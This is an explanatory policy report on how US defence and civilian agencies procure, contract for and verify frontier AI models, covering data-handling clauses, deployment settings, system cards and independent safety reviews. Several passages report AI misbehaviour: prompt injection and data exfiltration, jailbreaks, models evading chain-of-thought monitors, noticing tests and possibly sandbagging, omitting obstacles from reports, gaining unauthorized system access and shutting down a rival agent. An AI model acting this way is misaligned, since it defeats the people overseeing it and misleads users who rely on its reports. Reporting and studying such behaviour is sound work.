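The House Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* set an objective of putting new models on DoD's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. It left sections 1512 and 1513 in place and required DoD to make the faster process consistent with them. It also called for supply chain risk assessments, adversarial testing, and a register of each model's version history and security status. Thirty days might be enough to test a model's resistance to attack, but officials probably could not examine months of training in that time unless the vendor had kept good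 records and the government had already seen most of them.

The full House passed its bill on 22 July with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December the two chambers' leaders had a finalised package due for release within days. The package was not yet law, and the public could not see which AI provisions had survived.

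### What an agency could check

A vendor could show the agency records of its training data: where each part came from, when the company collected it, how it filtered it and which employees could change it. These records would be most useful after somebody discovered a poisoned source, because officials could identify the models trained on it. They would be much less useful for finding the poison, since nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens to look for 250 documents, and software filters detect only what they are designed to detect. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method for teaching a model hidden responses that never appear in its training data, so even complete records could not rule out a backdoor.

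Section 1513 requires DoD to protect training data as part of an AI system but does not require vendors to hand over records. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but such a summary is far too coarse to reveal a few hundred documents.

An agency can more easily check that the model is the one the vendor meant to deliver. A program can reduce the file of weights to a short code called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. The vendor can also sign the hash with a secret key, so the agency can tell who produced it. When the file arrives, an engineer on the secure network computes the hash again and compares it with the vendor's.

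Comparing the hash of the delivered model file with the hash of the original would catch tampering in transit, and repeating the comparison later would catch tampering after installation. A model that was already poisoned when the original was hashed would still pass, because the hashes would match. If the model runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's machines, the agency never holds the file, so it can't do the check itself and has to trust the provider's report of which version is running.

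The American laws and orders described here do not specifically require signed or hashed weights. Section 1512 requires a policy against tampering, which DoD could meet by requiring signatures or hashes. The White House memorandum comes closer, because it tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval". An agency that had recorded the hash of the approved version could at least detect a change to it.

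Testers can also search for hidden behaviour by feeding the model large numbers of possible triggers and comparing its answers. Researchers have held a competition to find backdoors in a similar way. The search works best when testers have the weights and some idea of what the trigger might look like. Without these, it can find a backdoor but can't prove that none exists. Souly and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations may miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The White House has ordered standard test methods for high-security AI systems in a memorandum that does not mention backdoors.

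Audit rights would let officials, or an assessor they trust, inspect the company. They could check whether one employee can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval, whether anyone still keeps the weights on a laptop, and whether the logs would record such copies. An audit is probably the best available check on theft and insider threats, because those risks depend on how the company works and leave little trace in the finished model. An audit covers only the company's security at the time, so the agency would have to repeat it.

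Section 1512 requires standards for auditing DoD's AI systems, and section 1513 could lead to outside assessments of vendors. Neither gives DoD an express right to inspect the machines a vendor uses to train its models. A contract could grant that right, but DoD has kept most of its AI contracts private.

Incident reports come after the damage, but they may be the only way an agency learns that a model it already uses is compromised. Defence contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects DoD's sensitive information or the systems that hold it. That rule might not cover the theft of a commercial model's weights from a training cluster that holds no DoD data. The EU's AI Act requires companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the reports go to European regulators, not American agencies.

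The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would close much of the gap. It would require DoD's frontier AI contractors to report stolen weights, poisoned training data, newly discovered backdoors and attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access through employees. They would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft of weights, or of a serious weakness that could allow one. DoD would pass each report to the NSA's AI security centre and other offices, and notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving it. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day she introduced it.

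## What do vendors promise about the government's data?

A company can protect its model weights well and still keep, read or reuse what customers type into the model. Agencies try to prevent this through contract terms, and several government rules specify what those terms must include. The rules apply to different buyers, and the most detailed one does not cover the agreements that DoD signs directly with AI companies.

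### Which rules apply to whom

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued the broadest rule, a memorandum titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). It requires contracts to "permanently prohibit the use of non-public inputted agency data and outputted results" for training AI that the public or other businesses can use, unless the agency explicitly consents. A vendor may collect and retain agency information only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. According to The National Law Review, the memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts once an agency extends them.

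Intelligence agencies are exempt from M-25-22, and so is AI that any agency buys as a component of a national security system, a category that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. A DoD office buying a chatbot to answer questions about travel policy therefore has to follow the memorandum, but one buying an analyst's tool for a secret network does not. Even where the memorandum applies, its ban on training with agency data concerns "publicly or commercially available" AI, so a vendor could argue that it may use agency prompts to improve a model it offers only to the government.

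DoD has its own contract clauses, most of which predate chatbots. Pettit, in *Information Security*, described the baseline, a federal clause that sets 15 elementary security requirements for contractor systems holding nonpublic contract information. A DoD clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, protects more sensitive unclassified material and sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents.

DoD's clause for cloud services, DFARS 252.239-7010, more directly addresses the questions an AI buyer asks. The pre-2026 version required providers to keep government data in the United States or on DoD premises unless a contracting officer allowed another location. Providers could not access, use or disclose the data except as the contract authorized, and they had to tell DoD if a third party, such as a court, demanded a copy.

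DoD has since revised the chapters around both clauses. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* put new text on information technology into use on 1 February 2026, and its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) did the same for information security and supply chains. Both are class deviations, so contracting officers apply the new text before formal rulemaking. The clauses belong to ordinary procurement contracts and don't automatically apply to an "other transaction" agreement such as OpenAI's 2025 award, so that award's data terms are largely whatever the two sides negotiated.

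The most detailed rule is GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote for large language models. GSA published a draft on 6 March 2026 (Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026)) and a heavily revised one on 17 June. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the stronger protection for vendors' intellectual property but asked GSA to narrow the provisions on data ownership and phase the clause in (PSC (2026)).

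GSA issued the current text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, although Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it a final rule. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is agency policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment.

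The clause applies to contracts that GSA awards, if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its government-wide purchasing schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA plans to update schedule contracts through bulk modifications. An agreement between DoD and a vendor contains these terms only if DoD asks for them.

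### What the promises mean

In 2025 the ordinary business terms of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic already promised not to train on prompts unless the customer agreed. Under GSA's broader clause, a contractor may not use government data, including uploaded files, to train, fine-tune or improve models for other customers without express authorization. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that the contractor may not sell the data or use it for advertising.

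The clause does let a vendor keep its rights in "general capability gains" that neither derive from government data nor reveal it. It could be hard to tell which improvements qualify. Suppose an engineer investigating a complaint notices that the model misreads tables in a certain military format, then writes new training examples in that format without copying anything from the agency's files. The vendor would call that a general improvement, though the engineer found the problem by looking at those files.

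Retention terms set how long a vendor keeps a prompt after answering it. Vendors' reasons for keeping prompts include fixing faults, showing users their past chats and looking for misuse. In 2025 OpenAI's standard policy for developers allowed it to keep prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

Deletion is complicated because one document leaves many copies. A search tool, for example, converts each file into lists of numbers called embeddings so that it can find related passages. When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the contractor to delete embeddings, indexes, caches, backups and any weights it fine-tuned on the agency's data, and to document the deletion, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The agency may be legally required to keep some of this material as records, in which case it must export them before the vendor starts deleting.

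Isolation keeps one customer's data away from another's. GSA requires "logical" segregation, in which customers may share machines while software keeps their data apart. A software fault can break that separation. In March 2023, OpenAI disclosed that a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Physical separation, which puts different customers on different machines, removes that risk but costs more.

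Location matters because a foreign court or government can demand data held on its territory. GSA generally limits storage, processing and access to premises the agency has agreed to or to services with FedRAMP authorization, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The limit on access matters because an engineer abroad could otherwise open a file stored on a server in Virginia.

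Some of the vendor's staff may need access to the government's data to repair the service. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) describes the data handling requirements in GSA's June draft as "eyes off", which usually means that software may process the data but people may not read it. The text in force gives cloud hosts and support, security and maintenance providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That is more realistic, though the vendor first judges what is necessary.

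The terms covering logs and telemetry cause more trouble than the others. Telemetry is the information that software reports about its own use, such as the time of a request, the account, the length of the prompt and any errors. It can be revealing even if it contains none of the prompt's text. For example, a foreign intelligence service would learn something from a sudden run of overnight requests from one command, all with Farsi documents attached.

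Under GSA's clause, the government owns two kinds of data. One of them, "Data Outputs", excludes metadata and logs. The clause also lets the contractor keep "service-generated data" and "analytics", among other things. But GSA added a definition of "government usage context", which covers information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works or allows a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The overnight requests would seem to fit both that definition and the contractor's list. Vendors and agencies will probably have to settle the overlap contract by contract.

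The government owns what the model writes for it, and the vendor owns the model. In practice, this stops the vendor from claiming rights over an analyst's summary or using it freely, and it lets the agency take its data to a competitor. GSA requires vendors to support export in standard formats. A summary of a secret report is still secret, no matter who owns it.

GSA requires contractors to report any incident that may affect government data in the model within 72 hours of discovering it, then provide daily updates until it is resolved. They must also preserve evidence for 90 days. The June draft would have required notice of any incident affecting any company that handled government data. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it doesn't cover breaches that nobody notices. A contractor that resells another company's model also depends on that company to report incidents to it.

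Under the standard commercial terms that GSA (2026) published in July, a vendor cannot weaken these promises by posting a new privacy policy. A change that affects the government's rights needs a contract modification that both sides sign.

The public knows much less about the data terms in defence agreements. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes several paragraphs of contract language on surveillance, autonomous weapons and the handling of Americans' private information in intelligence work. It includes nothing about training, retention or breach notice. The contract may contain such terms, but readers cannot compare them with GSA's.

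### One prompt in three places

Suppose the analyst wants a summary of a maintenance report on a naval radar. The report is sensitive but unclassified, so with the right approvals any of three arrangements could handle it.

If the model runs on the vendor's own cloud, the prompt travels there over an encrypted connection. The vendor's machines must decrypt it because a model cannot ordinarily compute an answer from encrypted text. The service may save the chat in the analyst's history and write an entry in a log. A smaller program called a classifier scores the prompt and the answer for signs of misuse. If the score is high, the service may refuse to answer or pass the exchange to an employee for review. The vendor can technically see everything, and its promises concern what it will do with that access.

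On a government cloud, the machines belong to an approved provider such as Amazon, but the vendor may still run its own filters there. OpenAI described such an arrangement for its classified work with DoD, in which the deployment is cloud-only, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and its cleared employees are involved. A prompt stays inside the approved cloud, but the filter scans it and somebody receives the alerts. OpenAI has not specified whether its cleared staff would see a whole prompt, an excerpt or just a score, or how long they could keep it. Filter updates also have to enter the secure environment, so the agency has to check them as it would any other software.

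On a closed network, the vendor hands over the model's weights but does not run the model. Prompts and answers travel between the analyst's computer and a server that DoD or its contractor operates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic cannot see DoD's prompts in this arrangement. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

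A closed network settles most of the analyst's questions about the vendor, but the same questions then apply to whoever runs the server. A contractor's administrators may be able to read the chat history, and its backups may outlast the project. When an agency uses Claude on a secret network through Palantir, Anthropic holds no prompts, so its promise to delete them has no effect. The agency needs retention and access terms from Palantir.

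### When the vendor cannot look

A vendor that receives no prompts cannot leak them, train on them or surrender them to a court, but it also cannot notice when somebody misuses the model. An employee might use it to compile a file on an ex-spouse, or an intruder with a stolen password might ask it to find every document about one weapon. The vendor's filters might catch either of them on its own cloud, but only the agency can do so on a closed network.

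Misuse by the agency itself is harder to prevent. Anthropic's policy for DoD barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described those limits as "purely contractual", because Anthropic cannot technically enforce them or directly see how DoD uses Claude.

The company can learn of a breach only if somebody tells it, and asking questions can be held against it. In March 2026 Emil Michael, a senior DoD official, said one reason for treating Anthropic as a security risk was that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies DoD with operational software. The court's record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality or about Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic's chief executive told DoD that the company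 had no objection to that use.

One compromise is for the agency to run the monitoring and keep the results, as DoD could do with the risk scores in Claude Gov. That would help against intruders and employees with a grudge, but it would do little about uses that senior officials had approved, since the alerts would go to people working for them. Giving an inspector general access to the scores could partly address that problem.

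OpenAI argued that its limits are easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements because its own filters and cleared personnel stay in place. But using cleared vendor staff lets more people see sensitive data, which is the exposure that a closed network exists to prevent. A cleared engineer who spotted a violation on a secret network also could not discuss it freely with colleagues without clearances, so the company might struggle to act on the violation.

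An agency could instead send the vendor only monthly counts of flagged prompts in each category. The counts would reveal little about any one prompt, but they would still show something about the agency's work, and the vendor would have to trust the agency's totals.

### Which promises an agency can verify

The network enforces a vendor's promise when the data has no route to the vendor. Logs can help show whether the vendor kept a promise if they record the relevant event and the agency can read them. For the rest, the agency has only the contract and whatever a court would award if the vendor broke it. Which of these protections applies to a promise can depend on where the model runs.

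| Promise | Vendor's own cloud | Government cloud with vendor filters | Closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on prompts | Contract | Logs of data leaving the cloud | Network |
| Deletion on time | Contract | Contract, with some help from the cloud provider's logs | Logs held by the agency or its contractor |
| Separation from other customers | Contract, supported by an assessor's tests | Contract, supported by an assessor's tests | Network |
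| Approved location | Contract, supported by an assessor's tests | Logs, supported by an assessor's tests | Network |
| Limits on staff access | The vendor's own logs | Logs of staff sessions | Network for the vendor's staff, logs for the contractor's |
| Ownership of outputs | Contract | Contract | Contract |
| Prompt notice of a breach | Contract | Contract | Contract |

If the vendor writes the audit log and an employee with administrator rights can edit it, the agency still has to rely on the contract. GSA's clause requires audit logging, and when a model works through intermediate steps such as searching files, the vendor must give the agency a summary of the steps it recorded. That summary would show which documents the model opened, but not whether an engineer at the vendor later read them.

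Encryption can reduce an agency's reliance on the vendor to delete its data. If the agency holds the key to the vendor's stored copies, it can destroy the key and make every copy unreadable, including backups. This works only for stored data. The service needs readable text while it computes an answer, and any text the vendor copied at that point would remain readable.

It is harder to check whether a vendor trains on an agency's data in the vendor's own cloud. The agency could put an invented phrase in its prompts and later test whether the company's next public model completes it. A completion would be strong evidence that the company broke its promise, but the lack of one would prove little, since models seldom reproduce a phrase that appeared only once or twice in their training data.

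GSA is more willing to accept documents as assurance when companies other than the contractor handle the data. The June draft would have required the contractor to collect attestations of compliance from the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The text in force instead calls for "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors that handle government data. A contractor may show those efforts with the subcontractors' own attestations, or with existing material such as audit reports and FedRAMP documents. Unlike an attestation, a FedRAMP package includes an outside assessor's work.

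GSA also reserved the right to run automated assessments of a vendor's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend its use at any time. Those tests examine the model's answers, so they would not reveal whether the vendor had kept prompts it promised to delete.

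## What do vendors document about a model's safety controls?

An agency assessing how a model behaves usually starts with the vendor's documentation of its safety controls. These are the training, filters on prompts and answers, monitoring, and rules on use that limit the model's behaviour. The large vendors publish a great deal about them, but much of it concerns the public product, or dangers that have little to do with agency work such as summarising a missile report.

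### What the documents contain

A system card is the report a vendor publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, invented facts, deception, and how well a monitor can follow what the model is doing. It also includes tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Some results in system cards come from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see how it fails.

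A safety framework is a policy an AI company writes for itself that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes the protections a model needs once it crosses one. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026, reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical dangers under OpenAI's framework. A company can rewrite its framework at any time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called Anthropic's framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

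Anthropic's framework also provides for a risk report every three to six months, presenting the company's evidence on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers AI that acts against human intentions, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover how often Claude gets a summary wrong, so an official would need another document for that.

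A vendor's usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do under their contract, can show what the vendor thinks its model does badly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for commercial customers bars certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

Vendors give some information only to government customers, and outsiders rarely see it. One example, made public through the lawsuit over Claude, is an email that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent DoD in January 2026. It explained in detail the limits the company wanted, which he said came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A reviewer would want that kind of information before approving a model, but Amodei sent it during a contract dispute, ten months after DoD had begun using Claude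 Gov.

### What federal buyers must ask for

In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies which of these documents to request. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and stay ideologically neutral. A summary that presented a claim from one unconfirmed source as fact would violate the order.

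Every solicitation for a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a model, system or data card. A general inbox is enough for the reports. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller or contractor, how much it learns depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

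An agency may ask for more if its plans for the model justify it. OMB's examples include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's), the kinds of answers that filters block, bias and accuracy test results, any training done outside the United States, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. OMB says agencies should, where practicable, avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as the weights.

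The OMB memorandum is much narrower than a security review. OMB wants the extra questions to focus on truthfulness and neutrality, and its examples leave out how well the model resists instructions hidden in a document and who receives a monitor's alerts. An agency can still use the answers more broadly when it compares offers, if its solicitation allows this. OMB does not require agencies to test vendors' claims, but it does tell them to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

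The memorandum exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them "to the extent practicable". Like OMB's earlier purchasing memorandum, it covers DoD's ordinary office tools but not its analysts' tools on secret networks. When the Department of Energy (2026) applied the memorandum to its own contracts in May, it referred staff to a NIST guideline for identifying national security systems. For exempt systems, OMB points to other policies, such as DoD's responsible AI strategy and the intelligence agencies' AI ethics principles. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

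### What a reviewer can learn from a card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that in early tests the two new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse. In one internal test, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed weaknesses in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tightened the default limits on help with hacking. As a result, Infobae reported, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. A military cyber unit might find the stricter limits worse for its purposes, and would need to run its own trial to learn how often they block legitimate tasks.

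An analyst has more reason to worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An intercepted document might contain a line telling the model to leave out one missile unit. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 recorded no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Earlier that year, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed that persistent attackers got past its defences more than half the time. The improvement looks large, though the tests may differ.

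Safety also depends on the software around the model. VentureBeat described an attack by the firm PromptArmor on Anthropic's Cowork, in which hidden instructions made Claude send private data to Anthropic's own internet address. The product's barrier blocked other destinations but allowed that one. An agency's tool has different connections and barriers, so Anthropic's figures for its own software don't directly apply to it.

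Cards are less informative about ordinary accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on invented facts in cases that users had flagged and another on health questions, but none on summarising intelligence. A vendor could hardly test that realistically, since it does not hold the secret reports it would need. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, which is relevant to the analyst's task. If the model could not open an annex to the missile report, it might summarise the report without telling the analyst that the annex was missing.

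Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors in some tests, according to a passage of its card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI extended its monitoring for unauthorized behaviour to all external use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring in "most" internal and external settings, so an agency would have to ask whether its isolated environment is one of them.

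Test results can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

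Outside testing does not always settle what a model can do. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspected that the model had held back in some of the tests, but that is a guess, and the two sets of tests may have measured different things.

### When the card describes a different product

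Commercial Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to its usage policy.

Claude Gov has only some of these safety controls, because its monitor can score prompts but cannot intervene. As of January 2026, DoD's usage policy also had fewer restrictions and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Any test result for commercial Claude that depended on the filters would not hold for Claude Gov.

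Civilian officials may face the same mismatch, because Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. OMB's memo M-26-04 describes the required cards as covering the model "as it relates to the product offering". An agency could cite that wording to insist on a card for the government variant, though a vendor might argue that the public card is enough.

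Even the public Claude behaves differently depending on how a customer reaches it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than with no system prompt through the API, the connection that software developers use. An agency that uses Claude through another company's platform depends on that company's instructions, so it needs the platform's test results as well as Anthropic's.

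Vendors also offer the same model with different settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted customers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a small group it had approved separately. Two agencies using GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore get different answers to the same request.

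The version may also differ, because approval can lag behind release, as it did for Claude on Amazon's government cloud. A reviewer who read the latest card would have credited that product with improvements it lacked. A one-page list of how the delivered model's version, training, system prompt, filters and monitoring differ from those described in the public card would probably help a reviewer more than a hundred extra pages of test results.

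### How far the vendor's word holds up

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared some of Anthropic's published safety claims with private evidence. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through acting against human intentions. Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low" in February. The Japanese outlet ITmedia reported that the change followed behaviour in tests, such as the model Mythos 5 shutting down a competing AI agent.

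METR based its review solely on the internal version of the risk report and called the review "relatively lightweight". It had taken on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR said Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not alter the conclusions.

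Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so a buyer could not assume that the next release would also be low-risk. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

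After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The monitoring described in the report covers Claude's use inside Anthropic, so the finding does not apply directly to Claude Gov. But an official who relied on the published report would have overestimated one of Anthropic's main safeguards.

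METR then got much closer access. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private risk report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

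In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot weigh the missing evidence. METR's closer access made its opinion better informed but harder for the public to check.

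Critics quoted by Mother Jones question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its reviews, and the reviews have affected what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of the February risk report, and expected Anthropic to change the public text to match. By June, METR (2026) had also tested the company's internal monitoring from the inside and found weaknesses.

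Vendors can also make honest mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident after they began assembling material for METR in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's copy would gain such access.

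Anthropic has had more published scrutiny than most vendors, which does not mean its controls are worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run outside the company's control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Forkast, METR found that the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. Except as noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

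xAI was not among the participants, so that review tells DoD nothing about the company behind Grok. Forkast also reported an expert panel's grades for companies' controls against large-scale or catastrophic harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+, and xAI an F. The panel graded company practice, and its marks do not measure how accurately Gemini or Grok would summarise a document.

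David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, resigned in protest in October 2026. He wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. As Mint reported it, he criticized OpenAI's pace and culture but did not accuse it of putting false results in the reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is working with more outside evaluators.

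In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies report results on various alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

DoD is better placed than METR to demand comparable answers because the vendors want its contracts. It could ask each vendor the same questions about the exact configuration on offer and request unredacted results under a confidentiality agreement.

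## Who decides the safety settings and limits on use after the contract is signed?

A system card describes a model's safety controls as they stood when the vendor tested them. The controls an analyst works under months later also depend on the contract, which may let the vendor update the filters, let the government ask for looser ones, or forbid some uses. Documentation of a safeguard gives little assurance if either side can turn it off soon afterward. Since January 2026, DoD has tried to write its AI contracts so that the government alone decides which uses are acceptable.

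### The order of 9 January 2026

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum gave DoD's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits set by the vendor. The memorandum also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

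A vendor can put its limits in the contract or in the software. Suppose a planner asks a model to rank bridges for an air strike. If only the usage policy forbids this, the model answers and the planner has broken a rule, but if a filter or the model's training forbids it, the model refuses. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads Hegseth's order as covering refusals as well as contract terms in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She reasons that DoD doesn't want to rely on a model that refuses lawful requests because of its maker's policy.

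DoD's main argument is that the law already sets the limits. Military officials consider extra company rules unnecessary as long as a use complies with US law, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which cites Reuters. Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, has said that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". Another, more practical worry is that people could die if a tool refuses a request in the middle of an operation.

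The clause also affects how much scrutiny a use of AI gets. According to Defense One (2026), the order requires a use of AI to meet only the legal standard DoD applies to force in general, not a special, higher one.

### What the vendors accepted

Google and xAI accepted an "all lawful use" clause for GenAI.mil, DoD's portal for unclassified work, and removed some restrictions on their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI also accepted the clause but supplied the public version of ChatGPT, with its standard guardrails. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's deal lifted many of the usual restrictions on use. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI gave up limits in the contract but kept those in the software.

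OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published part of the text the next day. The excerpts allow DoD to use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it will not accept their use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also points to its "full discretion" over its technical safeguards, its cloud-only deployment and its cleared staff.

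Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users had boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the purchase of commercial data. OpenAI also said DoD had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

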